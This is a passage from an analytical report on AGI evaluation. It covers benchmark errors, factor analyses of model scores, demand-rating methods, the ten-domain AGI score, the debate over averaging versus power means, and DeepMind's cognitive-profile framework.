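Keeping problems secret reduces contamination but doesn't remove errors. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts, that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, keeps nearly all of them private, though OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). A similar share of Tier 4, the hardest set, was corrected or removed (19 of 50 problems).

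Secrecy may even have helped the errors survive, since outsiders couldn't check the answers. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the errors distorted comparisons between models less than they distorted estimates of how good each model is. AGI levels depend on those estimates, because a system has to reach a fixed human standard, and a wrong answer key can lead to a wrong judgment about whether it has.

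Both benchmarks had more scrutiny than most. The best source on benchmarks more broadly is *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers used a keyword search and a language model to narrow down an initial 46,114 papers, then divided the remaining papers among 29 experts.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

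The review also found that 61% of the papers that gave a definition treated their subject as a combination of several abilities. It recommends measuring each ability separately, which matters most for agents. An agent might fail because it misread the user's intention or because it put a correct answer in the wrong format, and a single score doesn't show which. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, and following one can be difficult in itself.

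These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.52). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published since 2024.

### Looking for a general ability

Flaws in single benchmarks might matter less if many different benchmarks agree. Psychologists have long studied whether people's scores on different tests agree. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together.

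The input is a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. If the columns were unrelated, no single number could summarise a row. If every pair of columns were strongly correlated, one number would do almost as well as the whole row. In the simplest case, *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, and the first principal component (a close relative of the first factor) accounts for this share of the variance:

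(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If every pair among five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component accounts for 84% of the variance in standardized scores. A report that one factor "explains" most of the variance therefore largely restates that the benchmarks correlate strongly, without identifying the cause.

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that three factors explained 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Reasoning was moderately correlated with comprehension (0.51) but only weakly with language modelling (0.22). The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, though a second method better suited to small samples gave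 a similar grouping. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Several later studies found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a dominant factor even within creativity, where it explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains.

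Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, agree that there is a strong general factor but argue that it does not fully explain benchmark results. They compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted answers held back from the analysis better than a general factor alone. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark but worse on the one specific to informal reasoning. The more flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, so benchmark names are an imperfect guide to the underlying factors.

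The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, or 77% after he removed the general improvement over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

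Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively after he removed the general component, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialisation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the component, so removing it forces each model's five leftover scores to add up to roughly zero. The average correlation between benchmarks then has to be about −0.25, whether or not models specialise, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive, including competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with coding, are more interesting because removing the component doesn't force those correlations to be positive.

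A strong common factor among existing benchmarks therefore seems well supported, at least for models up to 2025. It is less clear whether there are also important secondary abilities, and four models are too few to tell.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, also from Epoch AI, puts the idea of one general ability to practical use. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

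*σ*(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score climbs as capability increases. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores.

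Unlike a plain average, Epoch's index can give comparable values to two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took. It can also keep rising after particular benchmarks saturate. But a single *C* can't show where a model is strong or weak. A model with excellent mathematics and poor memory gets an intermediate value that depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes. Errors in the benchmarks also affect the index. The curve rises towards 100%, so it will give inaccurate results for the best models on a benchmark where a sixth of the problems reject correct answers.

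### Why a common factor is not integration

A common factor describes a population of systems, in which those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The reason may have little to do with how any of them works internally. Krakauer distinguishes, for people as well as models, between a statistical *g*, which summarises these correlations, and a causal *g*, a single capacity that would produce them. In his data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with model size. Bigger and newer models are better at most things, which is enough to produce a strong common factor.

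The invented systems below show that such a factor can completely miss a failure of integration. The third column is the product of each system's separate scores, which is the rough estimate of joint success used in the earlier example. The last column shows that every system solves only two-fifths as many joint tasks as this estimate predicts.

| System | Reasoning / memory / planning alone | Joint tasks, good integration | Joint tasks, poor integration |
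|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% / 42% / 38% | 6% | 3% |
| Q | 55% / 53% / 57% | 17% | 7% |
| R | 70% / 72% / 69% | 35% | 14% |
| S | 80% / 78% / 82% | 51% | 20% |
| T | 90% / 91% / 89% | 73% | 29% |

One component explains more than 99% of the variance in the separate scores, so by this standard the systems' general ability could hardly be stronger. Adding joint tasks to the analysis wouldn't expose the problem. Multiplying every score on a test by 0.4 doesn't change its correlations with other tests, so apart from rounding, the joint tasks would correlate as strongly with the common factor in the last column as in the third. Factor analysis might detect integration if only some systems had it, but it can't detect a weakness they all share equally, because it discards the level of the scores and keeps only the differences between systems.

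Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 27 tasks, none of which tested planning or memory of earlier sessions, so the three factors they found couldn't have included either.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from the test questions, whereas factor analysis infers abilities from scores. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026. Their method, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), uses 18 written rubrics to rate how much each question demands particular abilities and kinds of knowledge. For example, an arithmetic word problem might demand a fair amount of quantitative reasoning, some verbal comprehension and no social science.

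*Scales++* (2025), which used the ratings to select smaller sets of test questions, lists 16 of the scales. They include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, attention, knowing what one doesn't know, and five areas of knowledge. In that study, GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on every scale. None of the 16 covers planning or memory of past events, which limits their use for tasks like the Lisbon trip.

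*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of demand ratings with an analogy from the high jump. If an athlete reliably clears two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three. If we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, we can't make that prediction without knowing how high the bars were. An ordinary benchmark score similarly omits how demanding the tasks were. With demand ratings, an evaluator can find the level at which a system begins to fail on each ability and report those levels as a profile. The levels don't depend on which other systems were tested, whereas a factor score can change whenever a new model is added to the analysis.

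As the main test of the method, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, an "assessor", to predict whether a given system would answer a question correctly. The assessor used the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They report that it predicted well, even on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing scores, because a set of factors can always summarise the data it came from. Traditional evaluation has had little success at predicting results on individual questions.

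The approach depends on choosing the right abilities in advance, because the ratings won't reveal any that the list leaves out. The *ADELE technical blog* defends this choice by assuming that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of foundational capabilities, which people, animals and machines may have to different degrees. Prunty and colleagues used a different list of 18 capabilities, which does include executive functions and several kinds of memory. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work required. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so an average would have hidden most of the variation.

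Having a language model rate the questions that language models will answer is also somewhat circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by people, and that such ratings agree well with those of human experts. That seems a fair answer for demands visible in the question, but it is less convincing for hidden ones. A rater that is given only "My flight's gone, please sort it out" could easily rate the request 0 for memory, for the same reason that the assistant didn't search its notes.

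Demand ratings are still more useful than factors for studying integration, because they identify tasks that require several abilities at once. An evaluator could choose tasks with high ratings for memory, reasoning and planning, and predict each system's success rate on them from its performance on tasks that require only one of the three. A success rate far below the prediction would be a sign of poor integration. The prediction would have to come from the single-ability tasks alone, because an assessor also trained on the combined tasks would predict the failures, and the shortfall would disappear. The tasks would also have to be new to the system, because a model that has seen the fix for a SWE-bench problem can solve it by recall, even if the problem is rated high for reasoning.

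## The ten-domain AGI score and the dispute over averaging

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose range and level of mental ability at least equal those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains based on research on human intelligence, each worth ten percentage points, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. A system's total is its AGI score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, or 58% in the paper's first version.

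The total is an average of separate domain scores. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objected that strong scores can hide a missing ability when they are averaged, and proposed a stricter way to combine the same scores. The objection is largely right, but the alternative also has problems, and neither method measures how well a system combines its abilities.

### The theory behind the ten domains

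The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three levels. The top level is *g*, the general factor that Spearman proposed. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, what they have already learned. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face or finding a path through a maze. The theory grew out of a century of factor analysis, including John Carroll's large 1993 survey of such studies. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

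Hendrycks and colleagues use the two lower levels and leave out *g*. In people, fluid reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that the same is true of AI systems, so they weight all ten domains equally.

The theory is appealing because its tests are designed to isolate abilities. A broad task may have several solutions, so a system that is weak in one ability can often complete it by relying on another. A battery of narrow tests makes this harder, which is also the purpose of a component test.

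### How the domains are scored

The table gives one example from each domain, with the points that the two models received out of ten.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | US Advanced Placement exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to multivariate calculus | 4 | 10 |
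| On-the-spot reasoning | Raven's matrices, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
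| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond to a signal as fast as an average educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most points depend on a threshold. A system gets both points for deduction if it matches the human level of 86% on a set of logic questions, subject to checks that it hasn't memorised the answers. On Raven's matrices, it gets no points below the human median, half from the median and all of them from the 90th percentile. A zero therefore often means that a system has some of the ability but fell short of the threshold. This matters if someone multiplies the scores together, because a single zero makes the product zero.

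Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing rough circles quickly with a mouse. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, is worth two. To earn the planning point, a system must score at least 90% on two planning benchmarks, and GPT-5 earned it. One example question asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. (The stays add up to 16 days because each travel day counts for both cities.) The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only order that works is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest. The question contains all the necessary information, and nothing changes after the system has answered.

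Planning is worth one point and the other reasoning tests share nine, while memory has three domains worth 30 points in total. A system that couldn't plan at all could therefore score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and the choice makes a large difference. GPT-5 would average 97% if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, but 38% if only reasoning and the three memory domains did.

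The score also falls short of an operational criterion in the sense used earlier. The paper specifies tasks instead of a fixed dataset, so that evaluators can use the best tests available and change the questions if a company has trained on them. This protects against contamination, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different evaluators may arrive at different totals. The paper also reports no total for humans. Few well-educated adults would get 100%, since full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariate calculus and a 90th-percentile result on the matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person, not just someone with a degree. Without a human baseline for the whole battery, it's hard to say how far below an ordinary graduate 57% is.

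In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No 2026 model has an official score, so the figures above don't describe current systems.

### The zero for long-term memory

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. The tests take place in a new session, so the model can't reread the old one, and evaluators must switch off external tools. Evaluators might show the model a phone number, a short story or a film, give it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then ask questions about the original item.

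One test resembles the Lisbon trip example. A user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155. After the system has had a week's worth of other experience, she asks it to calculate her body mass index. It has to use the new weight, even though her question doesn't refer to the earlier conversation. The paper calls this kind of test personalisation adherence, and it is worth one point.

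The zero may surprise people who use assistants that seem to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that two workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", hide the deficit. One is the long context window, which lets a system reread a whole codebase or months of messages each time instead of storing what it has learned. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

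The other workaround is retrieval from outside the model, which in their view covers up two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall facts from its training, so it looks them up. It also has no lasting, updatable record of its private interactions, and searching a database of documents is a poor substitute for one.

Whether these workarounds should count depends on what is being tested. An assistant that writes notes to a file and reads them a week later has kept the information, even if its weights have not changed. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its memory software. Workarounds that succeed would count under both standards. The stronger objection is that the workarounds are unreliable, as the *MemoryArena* experiments showed for both long prompts and memory software.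 An evaluator could settle the question for a given product by running the storage tests with and without the memory software and publishing both results.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against being misled by contortions, in which a system's strengths cover for its weaknesses. This warning is in tension with their total score, where points for mathematics make up for missing points in memory. They acknowledge the problem, comparing the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts and pointing out that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

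### Fourati's alternative to the average

Fourati calls the problem compensability, the extent to which a scoring rule lets a high score in one capability make up for a low score in another. An average is fully compensatory because ten more points in a system's best domain raise the overall score as much as ten more in its worst.

Averaging matters little for deciding whether a system is AGI, because the average can reach the 100% threshold only if all ten scores are 100%. The dispute is about scores below that threshold. For example, the objection to describing GPT-5 as more than halfway to AGI is that a system with no long-term storage isn't halfway to general intelligence.

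The proposed replacement is the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* domain scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, it is

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 it would divide by zero, but its limit as *p* approaches 0 is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/*s*. Lowering *p* makes the result depend more on the weakest scores.

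A system with scores of 90 and 10 has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the generalized mean approaches 10, the lower score. A system with two scores of 50 gets 50 at every value of *p*.

Fourati doesn't pick a single exponent. The paper computes the power mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve, which it calls the area under the curve (AUC):

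AUC = ½ ∫ *M*<sub>p</sub> d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

A balanced system has a high, flat curve. An uneven one has a curve that drops steeply as *p* falls. Using the domain scores from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*, the paper reports these results:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
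| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% because it scored zero for long-term storage. Nearly all of the 24% comes from the half of the range where *p* is positive, because the curve is close to zero for most of the other half.

Fourati considers even 24% optimistic because the ten domain scores are averages of scores on smaller tests. The paper's appendix replaces those averages with geometric means too. GPT-5's reasoning score then drops from 70% to 19% with the original weights, or to 5% without them. Its hearing score drops from 60% to almost nothing.

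However, applying the method this strictly gives some odd results. GPT-4 had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, but none for culture, which includes recognising famous people and songs. Its average for general knowledge is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6%. Compared with an educated adult's general knowledge, 6% is too low for a model that knows a great deal of science and history, even if it fails on culture.

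The same doubt applies to whole domains. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine would have a geometric mean of 25% under the method that produced the published results, though nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. It makes sense to stop other abilities from compensating for a missing one only if the missing one is essential, and the formula treats all ten as equally essential. Long-term storage is much more plausibly essential than musical judgment, but the evidence for that has to come from tasks that can't be done without it.

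### The number that replaces zero

GPT-5's geometric mean would normally be zero because one of its scores is zero. The published figure is 16% because Fourati replaces any score below one millionth with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. The effect of this floor depends on the scale of the scores. The main formula uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which the floor is a hundred-millionth of full marks and the geometric mean is about 10%. The published 16% appears to need scores between 0 and 1, the scale used for the geometric means in the appendix.

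The table below repeats the calculation with several floors. It uses the first version's total of 58%, which seems to require a working-memory score of 50% instead of the later 40%. Using the later score would change the geometric means by at most one percentage point.

| Floor, as a share of full marks | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-5's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% (a millionth on the 0–100 scale) | 10% | 23% |
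| 0.0001% (a millionth on the 0–1 scale) | 16% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 29% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 5% | 46% | 45% |

All the rows use the same GPT-5 scores and differ only in the floor. With ten domains and one zero, the geometric mean contains the tenth root of the floor, so dividing the floor by ten always lowers the result by about a fifth. The AUC changes less when the floor is tiny, but it still almost doubles over the range in the table.

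Fourati suggests that the floor can be seen as the smallest detectable competence, or as noise in the measurement. On that reading, a floor of one millionth is far too small, because the published domain scores move in steps of 10 percentage points, which are too coarse to distinguish 0% from 4%. A floor of half a step, or 5%, gives GPT-5 an AUC of 45%, which is much closer to the ordinary average than to the headline figure of 24%.

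The floor can also change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in storage, like the amnesiac system in the earlier warning, and another scores 30% in all ten. With a floor of one millionth of full marks, their geometric means are 25% and 30%, so the second system ranks higher. With a floor of 1%, the means are 63% and 30%, so the first ranks higher.

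A related problem is that the geometric mean rises sharply when an ability's score first moves above zero. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose storage score rises from 0% to 30%, which raises the geometric mean from 16% to 55%, and presents this as evidence that small improvements in the weakest ability greatly increase coherence. But raising storage from 0% to 1% would already bring the mean to 39%, so more than half of the gain comes from the first percentage point. Since most of the underlying tests award points only above a threshold, a system could get that part of the gain by barely passing a test it had previously barely failed.

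The ordinary average is still flawed, since it would give the amnesiac system 90%. But these results show that the AUC can't be used as a measurement unless the floor is justified and published with it. A simpler rule would be to require a minimum score in every essential domain. GPT-5 would fail because it scored zero for storage, and no floor below the required minimum would change that. Fourati objects that a score equal to the weakest domain stays the same until that domain improves. This is a drawback for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether a system has reached a level. Evaluators can also report unevenness separately from the average, as Google DeepMind's jaggedness index does.

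### The claimed match with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati argues that the AUC is more accurate than the average by comparing both with results on difficult benchmarks. The main comparison is with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on it and GPT-5 on its high setting scored about 10%. Both scores are closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24% than to its average of 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on another reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its AUC of 7%.

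This was weak evidence even at the time. It covers only two models, each compared on a different benchmark, and two low numbers can easily be close by chance. ARC-AGI-2 also gave quite different scores for two versions of GPT-5, although the comparison uses one AUC for both. Elsewhere in the same paper, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an AUC of 67% across 17 benchmarks but scores 31% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. That AUC comes from a different list of abilities, so it doesn't refute the match, but it shows how much the result depends on the list.

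Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen a great deal. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that compiles results, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85% in April 2026. The newsletter is a secondary source, but the comparison fails unless this figure is wrong by a very large margin.

A zero for long-term storage limits the AUC. With the floor that reproduces the published figures, even a system with full marks in the other nine domains gets only 38%. For the match to hold, GPT-5.5 would need an AUC of roughly 85%, which would require large improvements in remembering things between sessions and in its other weak domains. That cannot be ruled out, because nobody seems to have published domain scores for it. But there is little reason to expect a link, because a system can solve a visual puzzle without remembering anything from last week. ARC-AGI-2 scores can therefore rise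 while the storage score stays at zero, and the AUC would hardly change.

A fairer test would check, across many systems, whether the AUC predicts success better than the average does on tasks that need most of the ten domains at once. If it did, that would be a good reason to prefer the AUC. Fourati reports no such comparison.

### Whether human tests carry over to machines

Both scoring rules start from tests designed for people, and psychologists and measurement specialists have raised several doubts about that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, accepts that standardised tests make a procedure repeatable. But it points out that this doesn't establish measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two different groups. Someone also has to choose the weights, how to adapt the tests and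 how to combine the scores, so the final score is less firmly grounded than the theory behind it.

Working memory illustrates the problem. A person who hears a list of digits and repeats it in reverse has to hold the digits in mind, and people differ in how many they can hold. A language model has the digits in its context window throughout. For a model, the test may measure something closer to careful copying. If so, full marks are weak evidence that the model can keep track of a landing time and a hotel's reception hours while it compares flights.

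The objection also affects the argument for the stricter measure. Fourati cites studies showing that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and takes this as a sign that abilities support one another. But psychometricians disagree about why the scores correlate, and Krakauer summarises several explanations. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many elementary processes. Others hold that abilities strengthen one another as a person develops. The second explanation fits Fourati's argument better, but neither was meant for language models. It is better to test directly whether a weak ability limits an AI system on tasks that also need a strong one, as paired-capability benchmarks such as CrossEval do.

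Some psychometricians also question whether these tests show intelligence. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They concluded that the models were better described as having "achievement" than intelligence, because the results resembled crystallised knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning. Later reasoning models may have changed this, since GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning where GPT-4 had scored zero. But the distinction between achievement and intelligence is useful, because practice material for many of the tests is easy to find in a training set.

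Krakauer adds that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many of them someone has. By that usage, the ten-domain total measures breadth and level rather than general intelligence. Breadth and level are closer to what most people mean by AGI, so the difference is mainly one of vocabulary. But the research supporting *g* in people can't be used to support the total.

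CHC theory has critics within psychometrics too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two critical articles from 2019, John Wasserman's "Deconstructing CHC" and a review of challenges to the theory by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, but don't reply to them. Their co-author Kevin McGrew has spent years developing and revising the theory. His involvement is a reason to trust the paper's description of the theory, but not a reason to think the theory applies to machines.

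The paper's caution about fluid reasoning is probably its best defence on that question. If nobody knows how abilities relate in an AI system, equal weights are a reasonable starting point, provided that readers treat the total as a summary of ten results and not as a measure of progress towards AGI. An average discards information that later users may need. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes it a general requirement that a report keep enough detail to support the claims people will base on it. For example, someone choosing an assistant to manage her travel needs to know about the zero for storage, which the total of 57 doesn't show.

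### Even scores and joint tasks

Even if everyone agreed on the domains, the weights and the floor, and a system's scores were perfectly even, something would still be missing, as the invented systems from the start show. The table combines those systems' separate scores for reasoning, memory and planning.

| System | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 | Joint tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (85 / 85 / 85) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 60% |
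| B (95 / 35 / 92) | 74% | 67% | 60% | 30% |
| C (85 / 85 / 85) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 25% |

On these three abilities, A and C get the same score at every value of *p*, though A solves more than twice as many joint tasks, which require all three abilities. C also looks better than B on every measure except joint tasks, where it does slightly worse. No adjustment to the formula can fix this, because an average, a power mean and a minimum all use only the separate scores, so two systems with the same separate scores get the same result.

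Fourati describes the gap between the average and the stricter measures as a gap between "breadth of performance" and "integration of capability". As this report uses the terms, the stricter measures capture balance, which C has, but they don't capture the integration that C lacks.

The ten-domain battery includes some small-scale joint tasks as well as component tests. Hendrycks and colleagues note that complex tasks rarely use one domain alone. Answering questions about a three-hour film takes sight, hearing and working memory, and the body mass index question takes memory and arithmetic. However, each of these tests contributes points to only one domain, and the scoring doesn't compare the result with how well the system does on the parts. If a system fails the film questions, the score doesn't show whether it misheard the dialogue, forgot the opening scenes or couldn't connect the two.

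A system with high scores for storage and planning may still be unable to plan from what it has stored. In a paper on chains of evidence, Reynolds shows why this kind of inference can fail even when each part of it is well supported. One example is legal research software. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools were built to retrieve real documents, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The vendors could be right about retrieval and still wrong about the answers, because nobody had tested whether retrieving real documents prevented hallucinations.

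The ten-domain score also lists no test that requires a plan based on something the system learned in an earlier session. Its planning questions supply every constraint, and its storage questions require recall, a preference, a calculation or a known procedure. An assistant could therefore book the third-floor room in Lisbon even if it had earned all ten points for storage and the one for planning.

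## Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles and the jaggedness index

Two Google DeepMind papers from 2026 propose ways to keep a weakness such as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory visible. In the March framework, Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of people on ten faculties and report a result for each. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how uneven a system's abilities are compared with people's. Both papers use human baselines, but the ten-domain AGI score has no human baseline for its total. Two of the March framework's ten faculties involve using several abilities together, so the framework could in principle detect a system like C, which is good at each ability but poor at combining them.

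### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew their list of ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They describe eight as basic building blocks and the other two as composites.

| Faculty | Some of the abilities it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing, hearing, taking in text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer commands |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters for a goal, noticing unexpected changes |
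| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from rewards or by watching others |
| Memory | Keeping track of facts, events and skills; forgetting what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, calculation |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging one's confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Planning, keeping to a goal, suppressing habits, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Unfamiliar puzzles, mathematics, everyday problems, scientific discovery |
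| Social cognition (composite) | Reading social cues, working out what others think, negotiating |

Executive functions include six abilities: planning, setting and keeping goals, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, resolving conflicts between competing responses, and working memory. Burnell and colleagues don't say how much each should count. If all six count equally, a system that plans badly can still get a respectable score for executive functions, and a profile with only ten results won't show the problem. Anyone choosing an assistant to rearrange trips would need to see the planning score separately.

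### From task scores to percentiles

The protocol has three stages: test the system, give the same tasks to people, and place the system within the range of human scores.

Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure shows which faculty is weak. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private to prevent contamination, and they want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. The audit matters because errors in a private benchmark can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath. The tasks for each faculty should also range from easy to hard for people and come in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores on its own.

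Google DeepMind samples adults widely to capture the full range of human ability, but requires them to have an upper secondary education because many real tasks depend on knowledge people gain through formal education. The median of this sample is a very different standard from the one in "Levels of AGI", which compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. The median adult in a representative sample can't write much code, so a system could beat that adult at programming and still be worse than almost every programmer.

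A system's result on each faculty is the percentage of people in the sample that it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

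Half the sample scores above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer people do so on all ten, as the middle pattern requires. Only one person in 1,024 would if the faculties were unrelated, or one in 11 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed. A system above all ten medians would therefore be more consistently good than most people. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the share of people it beats on all ten at once could be much smaller.

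They also want every result to include an estimate of its uncertainty, which can come from poor tasks, tests that don't isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. A later benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, tests for this randomness by using 544 simple prompts to check whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

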